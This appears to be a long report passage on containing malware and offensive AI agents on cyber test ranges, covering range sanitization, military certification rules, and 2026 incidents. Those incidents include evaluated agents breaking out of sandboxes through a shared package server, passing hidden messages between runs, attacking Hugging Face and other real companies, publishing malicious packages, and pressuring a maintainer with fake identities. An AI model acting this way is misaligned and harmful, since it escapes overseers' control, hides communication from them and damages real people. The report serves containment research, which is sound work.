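The National Cyber Range shares its equipment between customers. In the briefing he gave as its director, Christensen described an automated cycle that begins and ends with a common pool:

1. Staff and customer define the test with a specification tool.
2. An allocation tool works out what equipment the test needs and assigns it from the pool.
3. Provisioning tools wire the equipment together.
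4. Configuration tools install and set up the software.
5. The event team runs the test and collects data.
6. A sanitization tool cleans the equipment and "virtually" puts it back in the pool.

The last step returns equipment "virtually", meaning that the server stays in its rack and the range can assign it to somebody else. This is fast, but it relies heavily on the sanitization tool, because Christensen's cycle has no separate inspection between the cleaning and the return to the pool. The tool may well check its own work, but a fault in it could then affect both the cleaning and the check.

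Customers could choose how much of the work to do themselves. Even those who wanted the least help got a range that the staff had built and verified, and the staff supported the sanitization at the end. Leaving this job to customers would be unwise, because by then they have their results and little reason to stay. Christensen also said that automation reduces human error, which is probably its most dependable benefit. If the software has to clean a server before releasing it, the step won't be missed because someone forgot, as happened in Texas.

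The Test Resource Management Center describes the cleaning as a service for range-provided test equipment. A customer's own equipment needs a separate decision. If a contractor connects its own missile controller to a network full of live malware, somebody has to decide whether the controller can safely go back to the contractor's laboratory.

### The claim about uncharacterized code

According to Christensen, sanitization lets the range reuse equipment even after exposure to the most sophisticated uncharacterized code. DETER's designers did not promise this for firmware malware (class 3B on their scale) or unknown code (class 4).

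Ostrenga and colleagues planned to switch each machine off and on, fill its disks with zeros, and run an antivirus scan before returning it to the pool. They allowed for extra rounds of restarting and wiping in particular cases. They were cautious because these tools can't restore firmware or confirm that unknown code is gone.

The stronger claim could hold, because a range can remove malware without recognizing it. If staff restore every place that could hold code, working from outside the machine and using trusted copies, they will remove a new government implant as well as an old worm. The difficulty is restoring every such place. Missing one chip is enough to defeat the method, and a malware author who knows how the range cleans its machines will look for that chip.

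The nearest public evidence is about the rival prototype. LaBarge's George Washington University dissertation, *An Automated System for Rapid and Secure Device Sanitization*, describes a system that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for servers, switches and routers and tested on several types of device. The first two phases of DARPA's range program funded the work. LaBarge reported that the system cut sanitization time by a factor of about ten and made cleaning significantly more effective by removing persistent malware as well as data.

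This shows that engineers on the DARPA program took firmware and similar hiding places seriously and had a working method, but it doesn't establish that Lockheed Martin's range in Orlando uses the same one. A successful test against known implants also doesn't show whether the method would work against one hidden somewhere the testers didn't think of.

Experience on the range is even weaker evidence. No public account, including DARPA's in *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks*, describes malware surviving from one event to the next. But an implant that stayed hidden would go unreported, and the Pentagon might not publish a failure it found. The independent validation that Christensen mentioned adds little, because he gave no details.

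On this evidence, the range can probably clean its equipment of ordinary malware quickly and reliably. The claim that it can also remove the most sophisticated code comes only from the operator. A customer with a very sensitive program could reasonably ask for new or dedicated hardware, or at least for a list of the chips that the sanitization tool restores.

### Releasing results

The wipe destroys the experimenter's results along with the malware unless somebody saves them first. In the DETER plan, an experimenter could save files to an external drive attached to the Malware Archive server. The release then took five steps:

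1. While the experiment is still running, the experimenter copies the useful logs and recordings to the external drive.
2. The control system restarts the test machines and fills their disks with zeros. It switches off the archive server without wiping it.
3. The archive server starts again from a special extraction image, behind the same kind of firewall, as the only machine in a new contained experiment.
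4. The server scans and cleans the chosen files and moves them to its own disk. The external drive then switches off.
5. The firewall lets those files, and nothing else, through to the experimenter's normal storage.

The machines that ran the malware are blank before any file leaves, so any log the experimenter forgot to copy in the first step is permanently lost. The external drive stays listed in the testbed's database as "dirty", meaning possibly infected, and staff have to wipe, scan and clean it before another experimenter can use it.

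The fourth step can be automatic only because the malware to search for is known in advance. The scanner still has to reassemble programs from recordings of network traffic, where a 150-kilobyte program is split across about a hundred packets. Staff can test this beforehand by hiding the known malware in a sample recording and checking whether the scanner finds it.

With unknown code, they have nothing to hide in the sample, and a scan that raises no alarm tells them very little.

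A range can still automate the release of very simple results by checking that a file contains only what it should. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how fast a worm spread among 1,000 machines and counts the infected ones every second for ten minutes. The result is 600 whole numbers between 0 and 1,000. A program can reject anything else without a description of the worm. Even if the malware controlled every number, it could encode only about 750 bytes in them, which is too little for most attack tools but plenty for a password or an encryption key.

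Traffic recordings and memory images don't fit into such a narrow format. Under the DETER plan, the experimenter could encrypt these files and write them to a disc or an external drive, which staff would send to the experimenter's laboratory. If the files were on an external drive, the experimenter could copy the key by hand from the screen. Encryption keeps the malware from running by accident in transit, but it also prevents anyone from scanning the files along the way. The laboratory that decrypts them needs containment as good as the range's. If the recording came from a classified attack tool, the laboratory also needs approval to hold the tool itself.

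## Certifying a range for classified work

A range, like a laboratory that receives a recording of a classified attack tool, can hold classified material only with official approval. In the United States, it needs up to five approvals before its first classified event:

1. accreditation of the facility;
2. a security assessment of the computer system;
3. a decision by an authorizing official to accept the remaining risk;
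4. an agreement for each outside connection;
5. approval of any cross-domain guard between networks at different classification levels.

These overlap in practice, because an official can't judge the risk of a range without knowing what it will connect to.

### The five approvals

Facility accreditation covers the building. If the range handles intelligence material, inspectors check the walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing of its sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits most of the Defense Department's SCIFs. These measures protect against intruders and eavesdropping, but they don't ensure that the firewalls inside are configured correctly.

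Assessors read documents, interview staff, inspect the system's settings and run tests, then report which security requirements the range meets. A large system nearly always fails to meet some of them. The authorizing official, who has formal power to accept risk for the government, weighs those weaknesses against the need for the range. The official can approve the range, approve it with conditions, allow only a limited test, or refuse.

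The Air Force's chief information officer appoints the authorizing official for training and test systems. The Department of the Air Force has designated its director of training and readiness for the role, who also sets range policy and oversees training resources. Someone in that position understands what the service loses if a range stays closed, but also has a strong reason to open it.

For test ranges, Air Force Materiel Command must also make sure that an "appropriately cleared" official covers each system used for classified tests, including those that handle SCI or special access programs. The official needs that clearance to learn what an attack tool does and judge its danger.

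The range commander manages connection agreements, which set out the protocols, timing and responsibilities for linking the range to another range, a sponsor's network or a company. For a test with live malware, a good agreement would also name the person at each end who can cut the link. When a range supports another military service, the Air Force requires such an agreement only "as necessary", so a commander could decide that a one-day exercise doesn't need one, even though a worm can cross a link in much less than a day.

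A guard needs approval both as a product and for the site where it will be used. The NSA's cross-domain office keeps a list of products that have passed laboratory tests, but a sound product with loose rules can still let dangerous messages through. The Department of the Air Force wants the guards on its ranges to protect data from compromise and to pass it unchanged. These aims can conflict, because one of the best ways to remove hidden code from a document is to rebuild it in a simpler form, which changes it.

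### Adding a remote site under the Risk Management Framework

The Risk Management Framework is the US government's standard procedure for deciding whether a computer system is secure enough to operate. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) defines the military version. Its seven steps apply to new systems and to changes to existing ones.

Suppose an Air Force range that is approved for Secret work wants to run malware against a real radar in a distant Army laboratory. The steps might go as follows:

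1. Prepare: The range commander brings together the people responsible for both sites and settles which machines belong to the new system. The Air Force also requires a needs statement for a new range location, with diagrams of the present and proposed networks and a list of alternatives, including doing nothing.
2. Categorize: Staff rate the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. The radar's performance is Secret, so disclosure gets a high rating.
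3. Select: Staff choose security measures, called controls, that match the ratings, and adapt them to the range. A standard control that deletes malware automatically would delete the sample under test, for example, so they apply it only to the machines that run the range.
4. Implement: Technicians install an encrypted link, a firewall that passes only the traffic the test needs, and a switch at each end that cuts the link.
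5. Assess: Assessors compare both sites with the plan. In the laboratory, they find a modem that the radar's manufacturer uses for remote maintenance.
6. Authorize: The official approves tests with harmless imitations of malware, but forbids live malware until the laboratory removes the modem.
7. Monitor: Staff watch for changes. When the laboratory replaces the radar's computer a year later, they have the new one assessed and ask the official whether the approval still holds.

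The Air Force supports the kind of adaptation in step 3. It recommends separate sets of controls for a range's management network, which configures and monitors the test, and its threat network, where the test takes place. This makes sense because the management network has to resist attack, while the threat network often needs weaknesses for the attackers to find.

Step 2 can miss the worst outcome. A worm could escape through the modem and shut down a hospital without the range losing, altering or interrupting any of its own information. Staff can still include the hospital in their risk assessment, but the three ratings don't prompt them to.

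The Army laboratory probably already has its own authorization. Department of Defense guidance on reciprocity lets one official accept another's assessment instead of repeating it. This saves much work on ordinary systems, but it is riskier here because the laboratory's assessors approved a place to operate a radar. They had no reason to ask whether malware deliberately released on the radar could get out through the maintenance modem.

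### What the 2025 construct changed

On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that it replaced the Risk Management Framework, which officials had spent months promising to "blow up". Later official records suggest that the framework is still in force and that the construct mostly regroups its steps.

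The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart from the Pentagon's chief information officer, assigns all seven steps to five new phases:

| Phase | Framework steps | What the construct emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, Categorize, Select | Ability to survive an attack, as well as security |
| Build | Implement | Early links to a monitoring system |
| Test | Assess | Validation and stress testing |
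| Onboard | Authorize | Risk review by the organization that will monitor the system |
| Operations | Monitor | Live dashboards, and a watch officer who can disconnect the system |

CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information center, keeps a chart of the policies that apply to military systems. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still listed the framework's governing instruction, 8510.01, six weeks after the announcement. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* runs to 28 April 2026 and records neither a replacement for that instruction nor a new one for the construct. CSIAC was keeping up with new policy, since in March it added a two-week-old manual on cyber testing. In July 2026 the DoW CIO also still listed the instruction, with "DoW" in place of "DoD" in its title.

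According to AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, officials introduced the construct with only a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the defense contractor Sigma Defense, asked whether the change was only cosmetic, because the framework was already moving in the same direction. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert doubted that the Pentagon could abandon checklists, since assessors must produce evidence for each control. A range that applies for approval now should therefore expect to follow the seven steps and face more demands for continuous monitoring.

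Continuous monitoring would help with the hypothetical radar laboratory, because it might detect a modem that somebody plugs in after an assessor's visit. But a monitoring feed is also a path out of a network full of malware. The organization that monitors the range would have to guard against malformed reports, as a range's control system does. A range with no outside connection can't supply a live feed.

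The watch officer's power to disconnect a system could also disrupt tests on a range, because behavior that would be an emergency on an office network, such as one machine scanning thousands of others, may be part of the test. The monitors could watch the management network closely and treat attacks on the threat network as normal, as long as those attacks stay there.

### The National Cyber Range's authorization

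In a conference briefing, the National Cyber Range (2017) said the Defense Intelligence Agency had accredited it at Top Secret, but did not say whether the accreditation covered the building, the computer system or both. This matters to a customer because inspecting a SCIF's walls and alarms reveals nothing about the range's wiring software.

According to the briefing, the range stopped work from about 15 August to 31 October 2016 to undergo a periodic security assessment and replace hardware and software. It received its renewed authorization to operate in February 2017. Around the same time, it tripled its storage and increased its computing equipment fivefold.

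Combining the assessment with the upgrade saved assessors from examining the old equipment and then soon returning to examine the new. But it also meant a pause of 11 weeks. The range had scheduled or run 58 events in the previous fiscal year, so at that rate it lost about 12 events. Such losses give range operators a strong incentive to put off changes that need a new assessment, even when the changes would make the range safer.

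### Writing the control system for its assessors

When Rosenstein and Corvese designed the control system for the Johns Hopkins prototype, one of their goals was that the software should "easily support certification & accreditation". The fixed templates and independent steps that helped keep tests separate also made the software easier to assess.

Suppose the system has ten kinds of step, such as switching off a server or joining two ports. If operators could run any five steps in any order, with repeats, there would be 100,000 possible sequences, too many for assessors to check. Some would be dangerous, such as joining a server to a new test before wiping it. If the program instead allows only 12 tasks, each with a fixed list of steps, the assessors read ten short pieces of code and 12 lists. They can check each piece of code separately, then check that each list has the steps in a safe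 order.

Two tasks whose lists are safe separately could still interfere if they ran together. One task might find a server free just as another was assigning it. The designers therefore allowed a task to run alone. An assessor could also run a sample task and compare the system's log with the task's list.

Assessors still have to test the switch separately, because reading the code doesn't show whether the equipment implements it correctly. The review is also valid only until someone changes the code, although keeping the code in small pieces makes it easier to see what a change affects. Rosenstein and Corvese didn't report whether anyone accredited the prototype, so it is unclear how much time their approach would save in practice.

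### What an authorization shows

An authorization to operate means that a particular official accepted the risk of running a particular system, not that the risk is low. An official might approve a range with a known flaw in its hypervisor because a test is urgent, and refuse a safer range that nobody needs. A customer can't judge the risk from the approval alone and should ask for the assessment report and the list of weaknesses still to fix.

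The approval also covers only the configuration that the assessors examined. This is a serious limitation for a range, which is meant to be rewired for each event. Assessors can examine the system that does the wiring and the limits it works within, but they can't inspect every future configuration.

Officials have acknowledged that approval doesn't guarantee security. The National Cyber Range told its customers that checking a system's controls is necessary, but that they also need to test the system against attacks. LoGrande told AFCEA that an authorized system may be insecure and that a secure one may lack authorization. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described it as a check at one point in time, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. She was discussing the certification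 of contractors, but a range's approval has the same limitation. The CIA's DevLAN was certified and accredited when an employee stole hacking tools from it.

None of these approvals proves that hostile code can't escape. Better evidence would come from having skilled attackers start inside a test enclosure with administrator rights and try to get out. The DoD CIO's construct includes penetration testing of high-risk systems, which could provide this evidence if ranges count as high-risk and the testers start inside. Testers often start outside and try to break in, which would show very little about containment.

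### How far secrecy controls also contain malware

A defender of certification could reply that the controls that contain secrets also contain malware. A stolen document and a worm may have to leave over the same cable, and a firewall that blocks everything except approved traffic stops both. Protecting secrets is in one respect the stricter task, because a single leaked password can be a serious breach, while a worm has to get its code through and find a vulnerable machine at the other end to spread.

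The framework is meant to protect more than secrets. The Department of the Air Force defines cybersecurity to include preventing damage to computers and keeping information accurate and available. A range that meets those aims will have many of the controls it needs against malware.

The reply is strong for a classified event with no approved path to the outside. If assessors have verified that no Secret file can leave, most malware can't leave either. It is weaker in four other situations:

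- When data moves up in classification: Secrecy rules forbid sending Secret files to an unclassified network, but generally allow unclassified files to move to a Secret one. A worm that travels upward discloses nothing and can still wreck the Secret network.
- When two sites have the same classification: If both are cleared for Secret work and share a test, secrecy alone gives no reason to restrict traffic between them.
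- When the malware is unclassified: A worm that anyone can download needs no protection from disclosure, however much damage it could do.
- When the attack is inside a permitted message: A control may correctly find that a malformed report contains no secrets and pass it on.

Controls for accuracy and availability partly cover these gaps, but mainly for the range and the networks it has agreements with. An authorization is therefore good evidence that someone has listed the paths out of a range and considered who may use them, but much weaker evidence that the guards, switches and hypervisors on those paths would withstand a determined attack.

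### Authorization rules for AI

The Pentagon issued several rules in 2025 and 2026 that mention AI, but public accounts of them describe no conditions for running an offensive AI agent on a range. The DoW CIO lists an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. In the framework, "tailoring" means adapting the standard controls to a particular kind of system, so the guide appears to cover securing AI systems that the department operates.

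On 8 September 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued Instruction 8430.01 on software. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction allows the department's components to use only AI applications and services that have formal cybersecurity authorization, and it requires security testing and review of AI-generated code.

These rules make sense for an AI assistant that helps programmers, but they are a poor fit for an agent under test, which may be there because nobody yet knows whether it is safe to authorize. If putting a model on a range counts as using it, the range might need authorization for the model before it could gather the evidence needed to authorize it. Requiring a person to review all AI-generated code would also defeat the purpose of testing an agent meant to write and run its own attacks.

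A range could instead treat the agent as part of the event, as it would a worm, and rely on its existing authorization. This would be convenient, but the assessors may have considered only ordinary malware. An agent can install programs, create accounts and open new connections within minutes, so the network may soon differ from the one the officials approved.

*DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) describes a July memo that covers the organizations that monitor military networks, including AI systems. The memo requires them to monitor continuously but gives them up to 72 hours to triage an incident (work out how serious it is) and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. A range that tests an offensive agent needs a faster response, from someone on site who can cut the connection immediately, without waiting for triage.

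## How AI agents reached real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests in which they should have attacked only simulated targets. OpenAI's agents broke through the boundary around their test. At Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for their developers, a mistake had left the agents connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

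Most of the evidence comes from the organizations that ran the tests. OpenAI published a technical report on its main case in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents at Irregular, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the British incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case at Irregular on 4 August. The organizations admit a good deal in these accounts, but each was investigating its own mistakes and decided what to publish.

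| Test | Intended boundary | Fault | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation, 8–13 July | No direct internet access | Agents defeated the boundary | Hugging Face's production systems and accounts on other services | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's evaluations at Irregular, from April | No internet access | Misconfiguration | Systems of three organizations | Anthropic, on 23–24 July, when it reviewed old runs |
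| OpenAI's evaluation at Irregular, disclosed 4 August | No internet access | Misconfiguration | One company's website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| AISI's evaluation, 25–28 July | Attacks only on the simulated network | Internet open on purpose | GitHub, other public services and real people | AISI, on 28 July; it stopped the runs within about an hour |

### OpenAI's agents defeated their boundary

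OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI provided a package server, an internal machine that every agent could reach and that downloaded programs from the internet for them. On a classified range, this connection would need a cross-domain guard. OpenAI used an ordinary commercial product, and the agents found flaws in it that its manufacturer didn't know about.

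The warning signs began two months before the intrusion. By 12 May, agents on separate tasks were leaving messages for one another on the package server. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team saw both the messages and the internet access at about that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server.

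The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port scanning, which means trying connections on other machines to see which ones answer. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

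Testers often want an agent to scan machines during a hacking test, so the scanning alone might have been a false alarm. The message board was a clearer sign of trouble because separate runs shouldn't have had a channel between them, whatever the agents were writing on it.

The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the server late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that the agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, built a replacement, blocked the weaknesses they had identified and reported the main flaw to the manufacturer. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

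OpenAI said that, at the time of the repair, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their on-call colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

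The repair removed the known flaws but kept a server that both the agents and the internet could reach. It might have stopped an ordinary worm, but the agents looked for another flaw and found one.

OpenAI's other defenses had mixed results. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their test environments. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package server instead. A firewall can work as designed and still fail to contain an agent that gets another machine to make the connection.

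### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

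OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Neither account suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write up the company's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' intent matters little for containment, because Hugging Face still had intruders in its production systems.

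OpenAI also later had to update its first public statement to include the limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, cutting off access on 13 July. Dubach added up Hugging Face's daily totals and got 17,613 actions by the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

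OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents regained internet access, and 23 since the June alert. OpenAI has since said that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached that result in hindsight, using an attack it already understood.

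The incident involved four of the five ways a test can cause harm outside itself. Agents reached the internet and communicated across tests through the message board. On 19 July, other agents moved up into the systems that ran the research environment and gained administrator control of a cluster. The same day, agents using a different model found signing keys that earlier runs had left in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Malware can pass from one event to the next in a similar way on a badly cleaned disk.

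The agents' earlier misuse of the server may also have affected the model itself, and wiping a server doesn't change what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents using that model devised a new way to leave messages on it. OpenAI found that improvised communication between agents had earned rewards during training, and thought this had probably made the idea more obvious to them later.

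### Irregular's tests had an open connection

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, its models reached real systems through a live internet connection, without having to break out of the test environment. They were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

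Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the misconfiguration. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) includes a slightly different account from a source, who said that the test environments had internet access to make the results more realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the mistake was in the agreement as much as in the network settings. Either way, a technician could have discovered the internet access by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment.

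In the most serious incident, the contractor had given a fictional company the name of a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't lead it to stop the attack.

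In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to enter more of that company's infrastructure. The model had earlier written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that the environment was simulated.

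In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic saw some grounds for optimism in this because the research model was the newest of the three, but warned that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios. A model stopping once is very little evidence about what it would do next time.

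The false statement about the internet probably made the first two incidents more likely, because an agent that is instructed to attack and told that nothing real is reachable has a reason to treat everything it finds as a target. The agents in these cases used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence about the test environment than about what the agents could do against a working boundary.

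The earliest runs took place in April, but nobody noticed them until late July. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It examined 141,006 runs and found six that had led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. Most of the environments may have had no open connection, so this rate doesn't measure how likely an agent with one is to attack somebody. The organizations that Anthropic contacted first hadn't detected the intrusions.

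In a very similar case at Irregular, OpenAI's model was also told that there was no internet access and attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. It found credentials for operating the site and used them. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same testing environment had involved other AI developers.

### AISI's agents had permission to use the internet

AISI was comparing two of its cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. Only the scope of the task barred the agents from attacking public systems. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but didn't specify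 how they could use the internet.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer (one of the people who look after the project) to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI systems.

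AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents didn't break out of AISI's virtual machines or attack its other systems, which is partly reassuring, but they didn't need to break out to reach the internet. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had given them unrestricted internet access, but not at all surprised by what followed. AISI accepted much of this criticism, saying it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

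On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. The monitor was a general one, not designed to watch the evaluation, and AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

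Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) went outside their scope. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would go outside its scope again, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

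In a few runs, the instructions also mistakenly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thought this had contributed to the agent's behavior, but it saw similar behavior in runs with correct instructions. In October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

OpenAI's data also suggest that very hard tasks encourage agents to look for a way around them. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

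### Willingness to leave the scope and ability to break out

AISI's July runs measured how ready agents were to act outside their scope when nothing stopped them, not whether they could break through a boundary. A weak agent with an open connection can cause harm that a much more capable one couldn't cause from an isolated network, and an agent that could break out may never try.

AISI studied readiness again in a 28 September report on GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that everything was simulated this time, including the open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 percent of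 runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which put malicious code into software that others would install.

The simulation let researchers count completed attacks without endangering anyone. In July, they couldn't let the attack on the open-source project continue just to see whether it would work. But a simulated maintainer may be easier to fool than a real one, and a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

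Astra's 29.2 percent is not comparable with the 8 percent of July runs that went out of scope. The July figure covers any unsanctioned action by seven models, while Astra's September figure covers only completed attacks. The comparison between Astra and Sol is sounder because AISI gave both models the same test.

AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol may not hold for other work. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, according to Socket, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehavior by Astra and 73 for Sol. In AISI's test, Astra did more than four times as badly as Sol. Both results could be correct, since most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone. AISI's conditions are much closer to the work of a range that tests offensive agents.

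Instructions can also affect how readily an agent leaves its scope. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The model was still capable of the attack, so the danger could return if someone changed the instructions or an agent disregarded them.

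Of the incidents in the table, only OpenAI's July evaluation is evidence that agents could defeat a boundary. The agents did this repeatedly, and OpenAI's first repair lasted less than two days, which is strong evidence against relying on a shared server with complicated software. The evaluation doesn't show how agents would do against a physical disconnection or a guard that accepts only a few fixed messages. A separate AISI benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, tests whether agents can break out of their environments, and a range would need similar tests on its own equipment.

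### Government and military ranges

The British case happened on a civilian government range whose operators wanted an internet connection. None of the incidents in these disclosures happened on a military range.

The absence of public reports of such incidents at military ranges is weak evidence that the ranges have contained their agents. The public learned about OpenAI's agents after another company found intruders and said so. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed old runs. If an agent crossed from one classified test into another, there might be no outside victim to report it, and the range's owners could classify what they found. They might also not know about an incident if they had never searched their old records.

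## Choosing containment for tests of offensive AI agents

An offensive AI agent belongs in class 4 of the DETER scale, with unknown malware, because nobody can predict what code it will write. The DETER plan relied on antivirus signatures to scan experiments on entry and on release, but neither scan would work for an agent. The entry scan would pass the model's files, which contain no malware, and the release scan would have no signatures to compare the results with.

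The plan also treated the malware as hostile and the experimenter, who typed the commands and chose which files to keep, as honest. In a test of an agent, the agent being tested types the commands. Rosenstein and Corvese assumed that every test enclosure in the Johns Hopkins prototype was already compromised, which is more suitable for such tests. On a range built that way, it doesn't matter whether a hostile command comes from a program or from whoever is running it.

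The order of steps that Ostrenga and colleagues proposed is still useful. Staff can rehearse with a simple script in place of the model, close the boundary, check it, and only then connect the agent. They can also record the test's current step on a machine outside the enclosure, as in the DETER plan.

### The five routes with an agent inside

Physical disconnection is as effective at keeping an agent off the internet as it is with a worm. Controls that permit some traffic are much weaker against an agent. Fantasm's limit on unanswered connections, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from logging in to a website with a stolen password. The two-tier model requires someone to guarantee what the experiment will do, and nobody can do that for an agent.

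Staff also have to look for indirect connections to the internet. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access. A transitive connection runs through another machine, as one did through OpenAI's package server. To find these, staff have to list every machine the agent can reach, and then everything those machines can reach. Even a server that only hands out software licenses could be a way out if it contacts its manufacturer over the internet.

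VLANs and physical rewiring keep the machines in one test from connecting to those in another, but they don't stop agents from communicating through a service that both tests use. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package server, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents wrote messages in folder names. Agents can pass messages through almost any shared service that lets them create something, so each run needs its own copy of every service.

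A range can protect its control system by giving each enclosure its own cross-domain guard, as in the Johns Hopkins prototype. It can't rely on a hypervisor alone, because two of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machines around them. OpenAI now puts high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent works) and one at the surrounding cluster. The two layers should run different software, or a single unknown flaw could open both.

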